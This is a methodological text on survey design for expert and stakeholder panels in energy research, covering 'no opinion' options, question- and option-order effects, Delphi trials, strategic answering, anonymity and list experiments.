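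Whether a scale runs from low to high or from high to low matters little if it is horizontal, the layout Menold and Bogner recommend. But seven labels rarely fit side by side on a phone, so a team may have to use vertical scales. It can then reverse the scale for a random half of the panel, so that any bias towards the top options roughly cancels out in the average.

Energy surveys often put technologies in the rows of a grid and the rating scale across the top. This saves space but makes it easy to tick the same column for every technology. If a fifth of respondents tick 3 for everything, and the others give one technology an average of 4.5 and another 2.5, the overall averages are 4.2 and 2.6. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6. In a web experiment that Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad published in 2004, answers to related items correlated more strongly in a single grid than on separate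 screens. Some of the extra correlation may come from careless answers.

Identical answers can also be sincere, because an expert may think that five technologies all deserve slightly more support. Asking about each technology in a separate question makes it less convenient to repeat an answer carelessly, but researchers still cannot tell whether identical answers are careless or sincere. Separate questions also take longer to answer, so a team that switches from grids may have to cut some items.

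### The dispute over "no opinion" options

The traditional argument for offering "don't know" or "no opinion" is that people without a view will otherwise invent one. The argument against is that the option also attracts people who have a view but would rather not work it out. Menold and Bogner report that asking people first whether they have an opinion raises the share who say they have none by 20 to 25 percentage points. This could mean that fewer people are inventing views or that more are avoiding the effort of answering.

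Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, used nine experiments in three household surveys to try to distinguish between the two explanations. They randomly offered or omitted a no-opinion option, then examined who chose it and how it affected the remaining answers. The option attracted mostly people with little education and people who put little effort into answering, and it was chosen more often late in the questionnaire, as the theory of satisficing predicts. Answers were just as consistent over time, and responded just as well to a change in the question, when the option was missing. They should have been worse without it if the option also screened out invented views. The researchers concluded that offering it may lose real opinions without improving the data.

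In one of their results, people chose "no opinion" more often when they answered secretly than when they answered aloud. This is consistent with both views, since people may have made less effort because nobody was listening, or they may have found it easier to admit ignorance.

The second reading would help explain why two later experiments conflict. When Sturgis and colleagues added "don't know" to the card interviewers showed people, just as many chose "neither/nor" as before. In Wetzelhütter's anonymous online survey of 1,282 students about student participation at their university, adding "don't know" reduced midpoint answers by 7 to 17 percentage points and skipped questions by 6 to 10 points. Midpoint answers fell most among students who had not voted in student elections and so probably knew less about the topic. Most expert surveys also take place online, where respondents who don't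 know the answer may well choose a "don't know" option instead of the midpoint.

### Specialists outside their specialism

The case against offering a "don't know" option is weaker for experts. An opinion poll has reason to record a citizen's vague leaning on nuclear power, because that citizen can vote, but a modeller learns very little from a wind engineer's vague leaning on the cost of nuclear waste storage. In Krosnick's experiments, the option appealed most to people with less education. Experts are well educated, though they may still choose it to get through a long questionnaire faster.

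The greater danger is probably that experts answer questions they don't know enough about. If interested members of the public hide their ignorance, a professor who has agreed to join an expert panel has even more reason to. Suppose 12 members of a panel of 60 know hydrogen storage well and rate its prospects at 4.5 on average, while the other 48 choose the midpoint of 3 to be safe. The panel's average is then 3.3, and the report describes experts as lukewarm about a technology that the specialists rate highly.

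An expert's "don't know" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the subject is outside their field, or that they know the field and think nobody can tell yet. The second is a finding, so the questionnaire should distinguish between the two.

### A format for a survey of several technologies

For such a survey, the evidence supports separate questions with seven fully labelled points, a midpoint with a definite meaning, and a way out that is visibly separate from the scale. Each technology should have its own page, which could look like this:

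| Part of the page | Wording |
|---|---|
| Knowledge rating | How well do you know floating offshore wind? I work on it / I follow the research or market closely / I know the basics / I know little or nothing about it |
| Question | Compared with today, how much public funding should floating offshore wind receive? |
| Scale | Much less / moderately less / slightly less / the same as today / slightly more / moderately more / much more |
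| Set apart from the scale | Outside my expertise / I know the subject but have no settled view |

The knowledge rating describes activities because experts may disagree about what "good knowledge" means, and modest people would rate themselves too low. It is still a self-report, and some respondents will exaggerate. Respondents who know little or nothing about a technology can skip to the next one, which also shortens the questionnaire. For everyone else, the team should publish results by level of knowledge, with the number of people at each level. Averaging all the answers could hide a difference like the one between the leading wind experts and the rest of their field. The page should also state current funding, since "the same as today" means little to respondents who don't know it.

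## Ordering the questions and the answer options

The order of questions and answer options can bias answers in two ways. In a question-order effect, answering one question changes the answer to a later one. This can happen even when each technology has its own page, because one page still has to come first. In an option-order effect, an option gains or loses support because of its place in a list, for example when respondents pick one policy from several.

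### How one question changes the answer to another

An expert might rate the prospects of hydrogen storage at 4 out of 7 when asked about nothing else. If researchers ask about batteries first and the expert rates them at 6, that rating is fresh in the expert's mind and easy to compare hydrogen against. The expert might then give hydrogen a 5 to bring the two ratings closer together, which is called a consistency effect. Or the expert might give it a 3 to show how far it lags behind batteries, which is called a contrast effect.

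In 2002, David Moore published examples of both from Gallup polls of the American public, and *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (2017) summarises his figures. Gallup asked whether various politicians were honest and trustworthy. Bill Clinton's rating was 7 points higher when the question about him followed one about Al Gore, his vice president, and Gore's was 8 points lower when he followed Clinton, so the gap between them shrank by 15 points. The gap between Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, two leading Republicans, grew by 12 points, because Gingrich's rating was 8 points lower when he came second and Dole's was 4 points higher.

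Question order can also shift two answers in the same direction. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) lists additive effects, in which agreement with each question rises when it is asked second, and subtractive effects, in which it falls. For example, if a survey asks whether regulators are slowing the energy transition and whether grid operators are, either question might draw more agreement when asked second, because the first gets people thinking about delays.

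It is hard to predict which of these effects will occur. Van Dooren, Larsen and colleagues, in *The consistency of question order bias in a changing political context*, repeated an experiment on trust in Belgium and found that the effects largely changed direction when they swapped the order of the trust questions themselves. A team therefore cannot apply a correction from one survey to another with a different list of questions.

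The shifts can be large enough to matter. *How does question order impact survey responses?* (Jones, 2024) describes a YouGov experiment on the public in which order moved ratings by about half a scale point when items appeared one at a time. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2026) found a shift of similar size among the French public on one of two questions about policy priorities, though it was only marginally significant.

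### Overall satisfaction among professional users

Question order can affect people's answers even about matters they deal with at work. In *Question order bias revisited*, Thau, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) surveyed people whose organisations had won Danish government grants for social welfare projects. Respondents rated their overall satisfaction with the agency that managed the grants either before or after rating specific aspects of its service. Those who gave the overall rating first reported lower overall satisfaction.

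In *Question Order Bias in a Survey on User Satisfaction with Public Services*, the researchers approached one contact person per organisation and received 458 answers, 229 for each question order (trial registration, Larsen 2018). They had planned for an effect of at least 0.25 standard deviations. With groups of this size, a difference must be about 0.18 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the estimated effect was probably at least that large. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, that is nearly a fifth of a point. Such a shift would rarely turn a good result into a bad one, but it could easily be mistaken for a real change between two annual surveys.

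The same thing could happen if a network company asked wind developers how satisfied they were with its grid connection process. A developer who is asked for an overall rating first may think mainly of an eight-month delay. After rating the helpfulness of the staff and the clarity of the forms, the developer has some better experiences in mind too. This is only one possible explanation, and the experiment cannot show which order gives the truer answer. An overall rating is more considered and less spontaneous when it comes last, but it also depends on which aspects the company chose to list.

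These respondents knew the agency from their own dealings with it, so they are a reasonable model for stakeholders who judge a policy or service, but a weaker one for engineers who judge a technology.

### A Delphi trial with patients and health professionals

In a consensus survey, question order could decide which items pass. *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes* (Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a Delphi survey, in which anonymous respondents answer in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers before revising their own. The aim was to agree on what every trial of surgery for oesophageal cancer should measure. Respondents rated, from 1 to 9, the importance of 30 clinical outcomes and 38 patient-reported outcomes, which concerned quality of life after leaving hospital. A random half received the clinical items first, and the other half received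 the patient-reported items first.

An item passed the first round if at least 70 per cent of respondents rated it 7 or higher, which counted as "essential", and fewer than 15 per cent rated it 3 or lower. Among the 71 professionals, who were mostly surgeons, 20 of the 68 items (29 per cent) passed with one question order but not with the other. An energy panel could use the same rule to choose the technologies for a scenario. If question order did determine whether 29 per cent of them were included, the scenario would depend heavily on the layout of the questionnaire.

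But two groups of 40 and 31 people will disagree about some items even if they receive identical questionnaires. How often they disagree depends on the share of all such professionals who would call an item essential. The table shows the probabilities for the 70 per cent rule alone, which requires 28 of the 40 or 22 of the 31.

| Share of all such professionals who consider the item essential | Group of 40 passes it | Group of 31 passes it | Groups disagree |
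|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 60% | 13% | 14% | 24% |
| 65% | 31% | 31% | 43% |
| 70% | 58% | 54% | 49% |
| 75% | 82% | 77% | 33% |
| 80% | 96% | 92% | 11% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

By chance, the groups would disagree on about one in three of the items within 10 points of the threshold. If the true shares for all 68 items were spread evenly between 40 and 90 per cent, chance would produce about 12 disagreements. If the range were 50 to 80 per cent, it would produce about 19. The actual spread is unknown, but the typical professional called 57 to 78 per cent of the items essential, depending on the type of outcome and its position, so many items were probably close to the threshold. Chance could therefore account for most, and perhaps all, of the 20 disagreements.

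Seventeen of the 20 items passed only in the group that saw the patient-reported outcomes first. The same people rated every item, so a few strict raters in one group can pull many items below 70 per cent at once. If the items were independent, such a lopsided split would be very unlikely. The group that passed fewer items did contain more strict raters. A quarter of its members called 42 per cent of the items or fewer essential, compared with 58 per cent or fewer in the other group. The typical member was almost the same in both groups, at 70 and 68 per cent.

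This variation suggests a standard error of roughly 6 points for the difference between the two groups' averages. A gap of 6 to 10 points in general strictness would be enough to produce the split, depending on how closely the items cluster around the threshold. Random assignment alone would create a gap of at least 6 points in about three trials in ten, and at least 10 points in about one in eleven. Of the 17 items, 7 were patient-reported outcomes, which this group saw first, and 10 were clinical outcomes, which it saw last, so neither position was clearly an advantage.

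Brookes and colleagues tested whether order affected the two types of outcome differently and obtained a P value of 0.357, which means that more than a third of trials would show a difference at least this large even if there were no such effect. They accept that the professionals' pattern was probably due to chance. An earlier abstract on the trial, *What is the effect of patient-reported outcome (PRO) item order on prioritisation* (Chalmers, Avery and colleagues, 2015), gave a P value of 0.096 for the patient-reported items alone. That figure matches a test that treats the 38 items as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

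The groups may also have differed for reasons other than chance. When the patient-reported outcomes came first, 83 per cent of the professionals replied, compared with 52 per cent when the clinical outcomes did. The researchers sent reminders only to the group with the lower response, which raised its rate to 65 per cent, so about a fifth of its answers came from people who had needed a prompt. The groups also differed in age, with 23 per cent of one aged 40 or under, compared with 8 per cent of the other. The gap in response may be an effect of order. Brookes and colleagues suggest that surgeons who saw quality-of-life items first felt compelled to reply that other things mattered more. If so, energy researchers have good reason to consider what appears on the first page of a survey, because it may affect who answers. But the gap is little evidence of whether order changes the ratings people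 give.

Resampling also gives an idea of how much small panels vary. Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, drew random subsamples from three large medical Delphi surveys and compared each item's median rating with the median in the full survey. The medians matched for 68 per cent of items with 20 respondents, 76 per cent with 40, and 80 per cent only with 60 to 80. Everyone had answered the same survey, so the mismatches came from which respondents were drawn.

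The patients' results are more convincing. The typical patient called 66 per cent of the patient-reported outcomes essential when they came first and 90 per cent when they came after the clinical ones. Sixteen of these items passed only when they came last, and none passed only when they came first. The test for an interaction gave a P value of 0.025. About nine in ten patients replied in each group, so selective response is a less likely explanation. Patients rated clinical outcomes very highly in either order, and those who rated them first seem to have rated quality of life more highly as a result, which is a consistency effect.

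Brookes and colleagues cite an argument that moderately knowledgeable people tend to make their answers consistent, while experts tend to emphasise differences. Their data support this weakly, since the professionals' ratings of the two types were further apart when the items came second, but chance can explain that result. For professionals, the trial is compatible with anything from no effect to a large one, as the 95 per cent interval for how much clinical items gained from coming last runs from 0 to 23 points. Until someone repeats the experiment on a larger panel, energy researchers should treat order effects on expert ratings as a plausible risk of unknown size. If a Delphi survey drops items that fail the first round, feedback in later rounds cannot bring them back.

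### Why the first or last option gains

When answer options have no natural order, the first ones tend to be chosen more often if people read the list, and the last ones if people hear it, as *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality* (2025) describes. For example, a survey might ask which measure would do most to speed up grid expansion and offer faster permits, more planning staff, higher returns for investors and more underground cables. All four are reasonable, so a respondent who is satisficing may tick "faster permits" at the top of a written list without properly considering the rest. Over the telephone, the interviewer reads out the next option while respondents are still thinking about the first, and the last option is freshest in their memory when the list ends.

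*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls of the American public, each with two answer options in random order. On average, an option gained 2.2 percentage points from coming last. About 19 per cent of the experiments showed a statistically significant gain for the last option and only 2 per cent for the first. The effect was larger when the question was hard to understand, when the options were complete sentences, and when many other questions had come before. It was also larger when the two options were not mutually exclusive. A question asking whether a country's main problem is slow permits or weak grids has this fault, because a country can have both.

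In written questions on difficult subjects, the average effect is similar in size but opposite in direction. Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2025), in *Asking about Complex Policies*, randomised the order of the options in questions about 40 complex issues before the US Supreme Court. Among 6,291 respondents in surveys over three years, options near the top gained an average of 2.8 percentage points, but the predicted effect was 17.4 points for people with little knowledge who answered long questions. The larger figure comes from a statistical model of the most sensitive group, so it is less certain than the average, but it is large enough to reverse many results.

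The respondent's education and the complexity of the question made no difference. Many energy questionnaires explain a policy at length before asking about it, on the assumption that this helps non-specialists. Jessee and colleagues recommend keeping questions short, even when simpler language would take more words. Their respondents were members of the public, but a grid engineer with a doctorate may respond like the low-knowledge group to a long question about the legal design of hydrogen subsidies.

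### General questions before specific ones

Handbooks commonly advise putting general questions before specific ones, because specific questions affect answers to general ones more than the reverse. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing outcomes for medical trials, repeats this advice and the recommendation to group questions by topic. It also mentions an argument that order matters little in written surveys, where people have more time to answer. However, the patients in the trial by Brookes and colleagues completed their questionnaires on paper, so extra time does not reliably prevent order effects.

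In an energy survey, putting general questions before specific ones would mean asking how much support onshore wind deserves before asking about noise, birds and local jobs. The overall rating then does not depend on whether the team listed two drawbacks and one benefit or two benefits and one drawback. If the team wants a rating that respondents give after considering these effects, it could ask the general question again at the end and report both answers, although some respondents will repeat their first answer to be consistent. The rule does not help to order equally general questions, such as ratings of six technologies.

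### Fixed order

A fixed question order exposes every respondent to the same influence from earlier questions. It also makes the survey easy to program and lets it follow a logical sequence. *Determining the Research Priorities for Adult Primary Brain Tumours* used a fixed order in a Delphi survey in Australia and New Zealand, grouping similar topics to help participants, and acknowledged that this order may have biased the results. The size of any bias cannot be estimated because all participants saw the same order.

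A fixed order suits surveys that track change, because a constant order effect cancels out of the trend. Changing the order can distort that trend. *Abrupt peaks in perceived risk of occasional drug use* reports sudden jumps in a repeated survey after a change in question order, and warns particularly against inserting new questions between old ones. A team that adds a page on small modular reactors to its annual survey should therefore put it after the pages on technologies already covered, or give the old version to a random half of respondents for one year.

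### Random order

Randomising the order separately for each respondent spreads an order effect across the options or questions, so that none of them always benefits, but it does not remove the effect. Suppose a team asks which of five technologies should receive the largest increase in research funding, and 10 per cent of respondents tick whatever is at the top of the list while the others answer carefully. Randomising spreads the ticks from that 10 per cent roughly evenly across the five technologies, but they remain in the results.

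| Technology | True share | Fixed order, tidal power first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 40% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| Hydrogen | 25% | 22.5% | 24.5% |
| Carbon capture | 15% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| Geothermal | 12% | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| Tidal power | 8% | 17.2% | 9.2% |

The fixed order moves tidal power from last place to third. The random order preserves the ranking, but because each technology receives a fifth of the careless votes, the results slightly understate support for popular technologies and slightly overstate it for unpopular ones.

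The team can also use the random order to measure the problem. If position did not matter, respondents would choose the top option 20 per cent of the time. Here they choose it 28 per cent of the time, because the careful 90 per cent choose it in a fifth of cases and the careless 10 per cent always do. From this excess, the team can work out that a tenth of respondents ticked the top option automatically. They can then recover the true shares by subtracting 2 percentage points from each result and dividing by 0.9. The correction assumes that careless respondents hold the same views as everyone else and always pick the top option.

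Researchers can likewise test for question order effects by comparing answers to the same question in different positions. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) did this with a Facebook survey that presented its questions in random order. It ran a separate regression for each question, with the question's position as the predictor, and found only small effects. The analysis used only completed surveys, about 30 per cent of the total, to keep dropouts from distorting the comparison. But people who finish a survey may be more careful than those who give up, so the effects among all respondents could be larger.

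Averaging ratings across question orders can hide the effect of order. If hydrogen scores 4.0 when it comes first and 4.6 when it follows batteries, the average in a survey that randomises the order is 4.3, a rating that neither order produced. Some survey researchers would keep only the answers from the first position, which no earlier question has influenced. Brookes and colleagues object that setting priorities means comparing items, so the later answers may be more meaningful. First-position answers are preferable for cost estimates, which should not depend on what else is in the survey, but respondents ranking technologies that compete for the same budget need to have seen the alternatives.

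### Rotated blocks

Fully randomising the order of questions can make a questionnaire incoherent, because an expert might have to jump from nuclear waste to heat pumps and back again. Rotating blocks avoids this by keeping related questions together and varying only the order of the blocks. Three blocks of four questions can appear in 6 orders, whereas twelve fully randomised questions can appear in about 479 million, so even a modest panel provides several respondents for each block order.

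Rotating blocks does not address order effects within a block, which the Belgian experiments suggest can matter even among very similar questions. The health study protocol *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* addresses these effects too. It gives each participant two sets of questions in random order and also shuffles the questions within each set. One set has four questions about extending life, and the other has three about improving its quality. The researchers do not mix the sets, because switching between them would be tiring.

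Sometimes one question has to come before another, for instance when respondents must say whether they know a subsidy scheme before they judge it. *Design and analysis for constrained order-of-addition experiments* (2025) sets these necessary sequences in advance and varies everything else. In one of its examples, easy questions come before difficult ones, and a memory question comes after the question it refers to.

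The options in a rating scale have a natural order, so a team can reverse them but should not shuffle them. Reversing them can still lead people to choose the wrong option. Pielot and Callegaro (2024) asked people to confirm their answers on a vertical satisfaction scale with the negative end at the top, and about half of the "very dissatisfied" answers were mistakes. Respondents expected the positive option at the top, and the two end labels looked alike. The end labels of a funding scale, "much less" and "much more", also look alike, so a team that reverses a vertical funding scale for half its panel should first check that people notice the reversed order.

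Respondents should also see items in the same order when they return to them. Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026) randomises a list of reasons to support nuclear energy and then repeats the list in the same order when people choose the three strongest. Brookes and colleagues kept each person's order for the second round of their Delphi survey.

For a one-off survey of several technologies, it works well to ask the general questions first and then show the technology pages in random order, with the same sequence of questions on every page. This keeps the comparison between technologies fair even if the panel is too small to measure the order effect precisely. The survey software has to store the order each person saw, because nobody can reconstruct it from the answers.

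## Getting candid answers from people with interests and reputations at stake

Careful wording, scales and question order help respondents who want to report their true views, but they do little when someone has a reason to misreport them, as a lobbyist with a subsidy at stake or a consultant with clients to keep may have.

### Three reasons for an insincere answer

Suppose an engineer at a gas network company privately doubts that hydrogen will heat many homes. Asked in a survey how important hydrogen heating will be in 2040, the engineer answers "very important". Perhaps the engineer knows that the researchers are enthusiastic about hydrogen and doesn't want to disappoint them. This would be social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. If the engineer hopes that the results will preserve a subsidy programme, the answer is strategic. Or the engineer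 may be repeating the company's official position, because the invitation came to a work address and contradicting the company could cause trouble.

Anonymity should help if an engineer wants approval or fears their employer. It does not prevent strategic answering and may make it worse, because nobody can ask an anonymous respondent to justify an exaggerated figure. Suppose a team averages 20 stakeholders' answers about the right level of a subsidy. Someone who thinks €50 is right can raise the average by €5 by answering €150.

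*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on misreporting and distinguishes between fear of material consequences (such as trouble with an employer), concern about what others think, and concern for one's own self-image. Self-image is harder to deal with because it matters even to people who are certain that nobody will see their answers. A physicist who has spent twenty years on fusion may not want to admit, even in private, that it will arrive too late to matter. Sincerely overrating fusion because one hopes for it is different, because it is an error of judgement rather than misreporting.

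The review compares survey answers with records of what the same people did, and the accuracy varies widely. In Uganda, 85 per cent of firms that had evaded tax denied it. In Norway, people's answers about whether they had voted matched the official register 96 per cent of the time. Energy surveys rarely ask people to admit anything as risky as tax evasion, so respondents are probably more honest than the Ugandan firms were.

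### Whose view the question asks for

Some of the trouble comes from questions that don't specify whose view the respondent should give. Suppose a team asks the director of a trade association, "What do you think of the planned capacity market?" (a scheme that pays power plants for being available). The director could reasonably answer for themselves, for the association, or for its members. The team should choose one and specify it in the question.

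| What the team wants to know | Wording |
|---|---|
| Personal view | Leaving aside your organisation's position, do you personally support or oppose the planned capacity market? |
| Organisation's position | Does your organisation officially support or oppose the planned capacity market, or has it not taken a position? |
| Prediction of others' views | What percentage of organisations in your sector do you think support the planned capacity market? |

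Survey results are impossible to interpret when some respondents give their own views and others give their organisation's. Suppose 60 per cent of respondents personally support a scheme, but only 20 per cent work for organisations that do. If half answer for themselves and half for their organisation, the survey will show about 40 per cent support, which is wrong as a measure of either personal or organisational support. If 70 per cent answer for their organisation the following year, the figure will fall to 32 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

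A question about an organisation's position also needs a rule about who may answer it. Three employees of the same utility should count as one answer, and the team should ask whether the respondent is authorised to speak for the utility. Answers from separate organisations may not be independent either. *Interdependent policy instrument preferences*, a study of actors in water protection policy, found considerable clustering, with actors tending to favour several of the same policy instruments. Shared interests could explain this, but so could coordination, and ten associations that agreed on a joint position provide less evidence than ten that reached the same view separately.

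An official position may be a tactical choice. According to *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, political actors whose ideal policy is out of reach may support a compromise they don't really want in order to block a proposal they like even less. A coal plant operator might endorse a carbon price because the likely alternative is a fixed closure date. The article recommends tracing how actors' stated preferences change with their strategic situation.

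### What Swiss organisations told the government and the researchers

Ingold, Varone and colleagues (2019), in *Are responses to official consultations and stakeholder surveys reliable guides*, studied advocacy organisations involved in three Swiss decisions, on energy, climate and water protection. They coded each organisation's position from its published response to the government's consultation, then compared it with the position the organisation later gave in a confidential written survey. They found that the two positions diverged substantially.

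The organisations tended to rate policies more favourably in the confidential survey than they had in public. The shift came mainly from those that had been defeated in the political process. Target groups, whose behaviour a policy instrument is meant to change, seemed to rate the relevant instruments more negatively in the survey than in public, but this effect was not statistically significant. The gap between public and survey ratings was larger for persuasive measures, such as information campaigns, and in the policy area where the organisations collaborated closely.

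It is tempting to treat the confidential answers as the truth and the public ones as posturing. The timing makes this unsafe, because the survey took place after the consultation, when the policies were already in place. The difference between the two measurements therefore has three parts:

survey answer − consultation response = real change in position + bias in the survey − bias in the consultation

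Suppose an association's consultation response to a levy scores 2 out of 5 for support, and its survey answer a few months later scores 4. It may have disliked the levy all along and given a more agreeable answer in the survey to avoid looking like a sore loser. It may instead have changed its mind after the levy took effect and did less damage than it had feared. Ingold offers both social desirability and a real change of position as explanations for the Swiss results. The association could also have found the levy acceptable from the start and exaggerated its objections while it could still win concessions, in which case the survey answer would be the honest one.

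The letters and the survey also differ in form. An organisation that writes to a ministry mostly describes what it wants changed, whereas in a survey it rates the policy. Coders may therefore find more criticism in the letters even if every organisation is sincere. This could explain the general shift, but not readily why the losers moved most.

A better design would send the confidential survey to a random half of the organisations during the consultation and to the rest after the decision. Comparing the early answers with the consultation responses would largely rule out real changes of position, and comparing the early and late answers would show the effect of the decision. However, Ingold and colleagues point out that political actors are reluctant to answer surveys while a process is under way. A team that can only ask afterwards should report what stage the policy had reached, and should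 not present favourable answers from the losing side as evidence that the policy had broad support when the government adopted it.

### Approved answers about sustainability

Most other evidence on candour in energy surveys comes from the general public. In *Misleading intentions?*, Gatto and Panarello (2022) examined a 2019 Eurobarometer survey of 27,438 people in the 28 countries then in the EU. Between 87 and 95 per cent of those who gave an opinion agreed with each of its 13 statements about energy policy, such as that the EU must ensure access to clean energy. They suspect social desirability bias, since few people would tell an interviewer face to face that sustainability is not a desirable goal. They recommend self-completed questionnaires, more anonymity and alternative wordings.

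The survey cannot show whether they are right. Every statement used an agree–disagree format, so acquiescence may have raised the figures. The statements also mentioned no costs, and it is hard to see why anyone would sincerely oppose affordable energy. Adding a price, such as a €5 increase in monthly bills, would give people a respectable reason to disagree. Having a random half of the respondents answer privately would show how much the interviewer's presence matters.

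Cohen and Reichl, in *Comparing Internet and phone survey mode effects across countries and research contexts*, compared telephone and online answers from 7,741 members of the public in 27 EU countries. Respondents considered eight hypothetical power cuts and said whether they would pay a given sum to avoid each one. On average, telephone respondents would pay €1.18 to avoid an hour without power, and online respondents €0.13. Adjusting for differences such as age and education reduced the gap to €0.73. Online respondents would pay less in every country except France.

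The same people said how they would react to a new power line 250 metres from their home. Survey mode made little difference to their answers. Online respondents were 1.9 percentage points less likely to say they would definitely not accept the line without opposition, a difference that was not significant at the 5 per cent level. Mentioning economic or environmental benefits made that answer about 10 points less likely. The effect of survey mode was significant in only three countries. Online respondents were more accepting in Greece and Cyprus and less accepting in Lithuania. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 27 countries.

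Cohen and Reichl suggest that social desirability may explain the contrast, though they call this speculation. Paying a small sum to prevent a power cut sounds responsible, so people may feel some pressure to say yes to an interviewer. It is less clear which answer about a power line an interviewer would approve of, because accepting it for the common good and defending one's neighbourhood are both respectable. The telephone respondents also came from different contact lists and averaged 54 years old, against 40 for the online group. Cohen and Reichl argue that such differences should have affected answers to both questions, but age could well affect how much people would pay to avoid a power cut without affecting how they feel about pylons.

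Experiments that assign the survey mode at random avoid this problem. Cohen and Reichl cite one from 2000, in which Ethier and colleagues assigned customers of a utility in Buffalo, New York, to a telephone or postal survey about paying for green electricity. The answers did not differ. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a Norwegian experiment after the 2019 local elections, in which 4.2 per cent of people interviewed by telephone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8 per cent of those who answered online. An interviewer seems to make some people less candid, but the effect here, 1.4 percentage points, is much smaller than the power-cut survey suggests.

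None of these respondents were chosen for their expertise. A grid engineer probably cares less than a householder about impressing a hired telephone interviewer. But the engineer could feel more pressure if the interviewer is a professor who might review their next grant application.

### Why promises of anonymity fail in a small field

Researchers often promise anonymity when they can only offer confidentiality. Nobody can connect answers to people in an anonymous survey, while the team running a confidential one can but promises not to reveal the connection. A survey that uses personal links and sends reminders to people who haven't replied is usually confidential at best, and experts who run surveys themselves will know this.

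Survey respondents can still be identified after their names are removed. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to identify 87 per cent of Americans. In a specialist field, much vaguer information is enough. Suppose 163 wind experts, as many as replied to the survey by Wiser and Seel, state which of 20 countries they work in, which of five types of employer they have, and which of four bands their experience falls into. There are 400 possible combinations of answers. If each were equally likely, about two-thirds of the experts would be the only person with their combination, and a colleague could find their answers in the published data. Real experts cluster in a few countries, which makes those in large groups harder to identify, but a colleague could still recognise the only respondent from a turbine manufacturer in a country with few experts.

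A published average can reveal individual answers. If a report says that two grid operators gave a reform an average rating of 3 out of 5, the one who answered 1 knows that the other answered 5. Written comments can also identify respondents, because people in a small field recognise each other's favourite arguments.

A team can reduce these risks by asking for less background information and using broad categories such as "Nordic countries". It can also withhold comments from the public data and not publish results for groups of fewer than, say, five people. Someone outside the field can keep the list of names, so that the researchers never see who gave which answer. These measures make it harder to compare experts by employer and specialism, so the team should decide in advance which comparisons it needs and collect only the background information they require.

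A promise of confidentiality should be short and specific. Bursztyn and colleagues report that people seem more willing to admit to behavior such as drug use when assured of anonymity, but that evidence on the effects of privacy is limited. They also warn that a strongly worded guarantee may alert people to a question's sensitivity. A promise such as "Only two researchers at the university will see your answers, and we will publish no result for fewer than five people" is more believable than a paragraph about strict confidentiality. It also gives respondents something they can check when the report comes out.

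### Self-completion, sponsors and indirect questions

Self-administered questionnaires are cheap and remove the pressure of an interviewer, so they are a sensible default for questions about policy positions. The choice of survey mode needs more thought in cost surveys, because it may also affect how wide experts make their uncertainty ranges. When organisations complete a questionnaire on their own, researchers can't see who fills it in. A questionnaire addressed to a technical director may end up with the communications department, so the last page should ask who completed it.

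The sponsor's identity gives respondents a clue about which answers will be welcome and what the results might influence. A hydrogen association will probably hear more favorable views of hydrogen than a university would, and a ministry drafting a subsidy scheme gives stakeholders a strong incentive to answer strategically. Having an independent institute run the survey should help more with the first problem than the second, because stakeholders will still try to influence the results if they expect the ministry to read them. Concealing who paid is not acceptable, and in a small field respondents would probably find out anyway.

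When respondents may answer strategically, it is more useful to ask questions that make exaggeration visible or require them to give something up for it. A team can ask a company for its actual grid connection delays, not just whether delays are "a serious problem", and request documents for a few of the cases. It can also ask stakeholders to divide a fixed budget between technologies, so that more for one means less for another. A hydrogen company can still give hydrogen the whole budget, but its answer shows what it is prepared to sacrifice.

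Indirect questions ask about other people. In one type that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, some respondents estimate how many others would *say* they agree with a policy, and the rest estimate how many would *truly* agree. If energy researchers think that 70 per cent of their colleagues would say they support a nuclear phase-out but only 50 per cent truly do, they evidently believe there is pressure to conform. With 50 experts answering each question and a standard deviation of 20 points in their estimates, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so a panel of this size could detect that 20-point gap.

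Respondents' estimates of their colleagues' views are better for detecting pressure than for measuring support, because people can be badly wrong about their peers. If everyone with doubts keeps quiet, each doubter may think they are alone. The question also has to define the group, since "your colleagues" might mean a department or an entire profession.

A gentler approach is to introduce a sensitive question with a sentence such as "Researchers differ in how far their public forecasts match their private expectations." Bursztyn and colleagues suggest keeping such introductions under 25 words and leaving out moral language. The evidence for these introductions is mixed, and they may encourage people to admit to something they haven't done.

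### List experiments

A list experiment estimates how common a sensitive view is without revealing who holds it. Suppose a team wants to know how many experts have publicly given a more optimistic forecast than they believed. A random half of the panel receives three harmless statements, such as "I have worked in more than one country", and reports only how many of them apply. The other half receives the same three statements plus "I have publicly given a more optimistic forecast than I believed". The estimate is the difference in mean counts:

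estimated share = mean count with the sensitive statement − mean count without it

If the mean count is 1.9 in the group shown the sensitive statement and 1.5 in the group not shown it, the statement applies to an estimated 40 per cent of respondents. Someone who reports a count of two could have chosen any two statements, so the count does not reveal whether the sensitive one applies. A count of four does, because it means that all the statements apply. The team should therefore choose harmless statements that rarely all apply to the same person.

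List experiments are very imprecise in small samples. With 50 experts in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the standard error of the difference in mean counts is √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2. The 95 per cent interval is about ±39 percentage points, so an estimate of 40 per cent would be compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to almost 80 per cent. Asking all 100 experts directly would give an interval of about ±10 points at most. A list experiment would need more than 1,500 people to match that.

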